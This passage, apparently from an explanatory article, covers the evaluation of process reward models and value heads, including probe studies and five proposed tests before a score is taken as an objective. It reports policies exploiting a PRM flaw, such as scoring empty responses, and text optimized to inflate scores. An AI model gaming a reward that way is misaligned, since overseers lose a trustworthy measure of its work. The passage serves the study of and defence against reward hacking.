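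Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes could find the fatal step. In ten runs with the smaller model, a probe trained to find it never beat a rule that guesses a late step from the chain's length alone. An average of several probes beat the rule in one of two settings. The step labels came from only 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix, so label noise may have hidden some of the probes' ability.

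Even an accurate probe would measure something closer to a belief than an aim. Anqi Zhang and colleagues stopped their reasoning models once the probe rated an intermediate answer as very likely correct, which reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. Without this intervention, the models kept reasoning even though their activations already indicated that the answer was right. A policy can therefore contain information that doesn't determine what it does next.

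### Tests before reading a score as an objective

PRMs and value heads still have practical advantages over these alternatives. A developer can submit any text, including text that no policy has written, and get a number for each step. Scoring also takes little compute. The baker's four steps need one pass through a network, while eight rollouts after each of the first three steps take 24 completions. Within their range, the best PRMs find most first errors in competition mathematics, and value heads roughly predict whether a policy will solve a problem.

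Examining a process reward model is most useful before it becomes a training reward. For example, having the model score an empty response could have exposed a flaw that several policies later exploited.

Tiwari and colleagues propose that a PRM's scores should ignore style, react to broken logic, resist text optimized to raise them, and improve accuracy when a policy trains on them. Adding the ranking of alternative steps and transfer to new subjects gives five tests, with resistance to optimized text as part of the last:

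- Alternative next steps from the same prefix should rank in the right order, according to experts or a few hundred rollouts. PPO value heads came close to chance on this test. If the score is a step reward, the tester should add the expected reward from later steps first, because shaping can reverse the order of the step rewards alone.
- Rewording should leave the score unchanged. The test should include solutions by a policy trained on the score, since that policy may have learned combinations of wording that are rare in ordinary text.
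- Broken logic should lower the score. A tester can change 180 to 170 without touching the layout, or delete everything after the opening sentence.
- The score should hold up on a subject absent from the training data, with labels from someone who knows that subject. It should pick better answers than random choice does, and about 90% of the steps scored at 0.9 should be right.
- Accuracy should rise along with the score when a capable policy trains on it. The measure of accuracy has to come from answer checks or expert judgments that the training doesn't use.

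Passing all five tests would support interpreting the score as the designers' intended objective on text like that in the tests. It wouldn't show what a policy pursues, because that requires experiments on the policy itself.

Optimizing text directly takes less compute than training a policy, but it can't replace policy training as the final test. When Tiwari and colleagues attacked the Qwen PRM with 100 optimized tokens, its average score for flawed solutions fell from 0.658 to 0.437, yet the policy they trained on that PRM still produced a response that the PRM scored too highly.

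The Qwen PRM's results on the other tests are also mixed. It passed Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test, and its scores responded strongly to changed numbers, but it mostly failed to help reasoning models and added little outside mathematics. A developer could reasonably use this PRM to choose among a conventional model's mathematics solutions, but not as the only reward in training.
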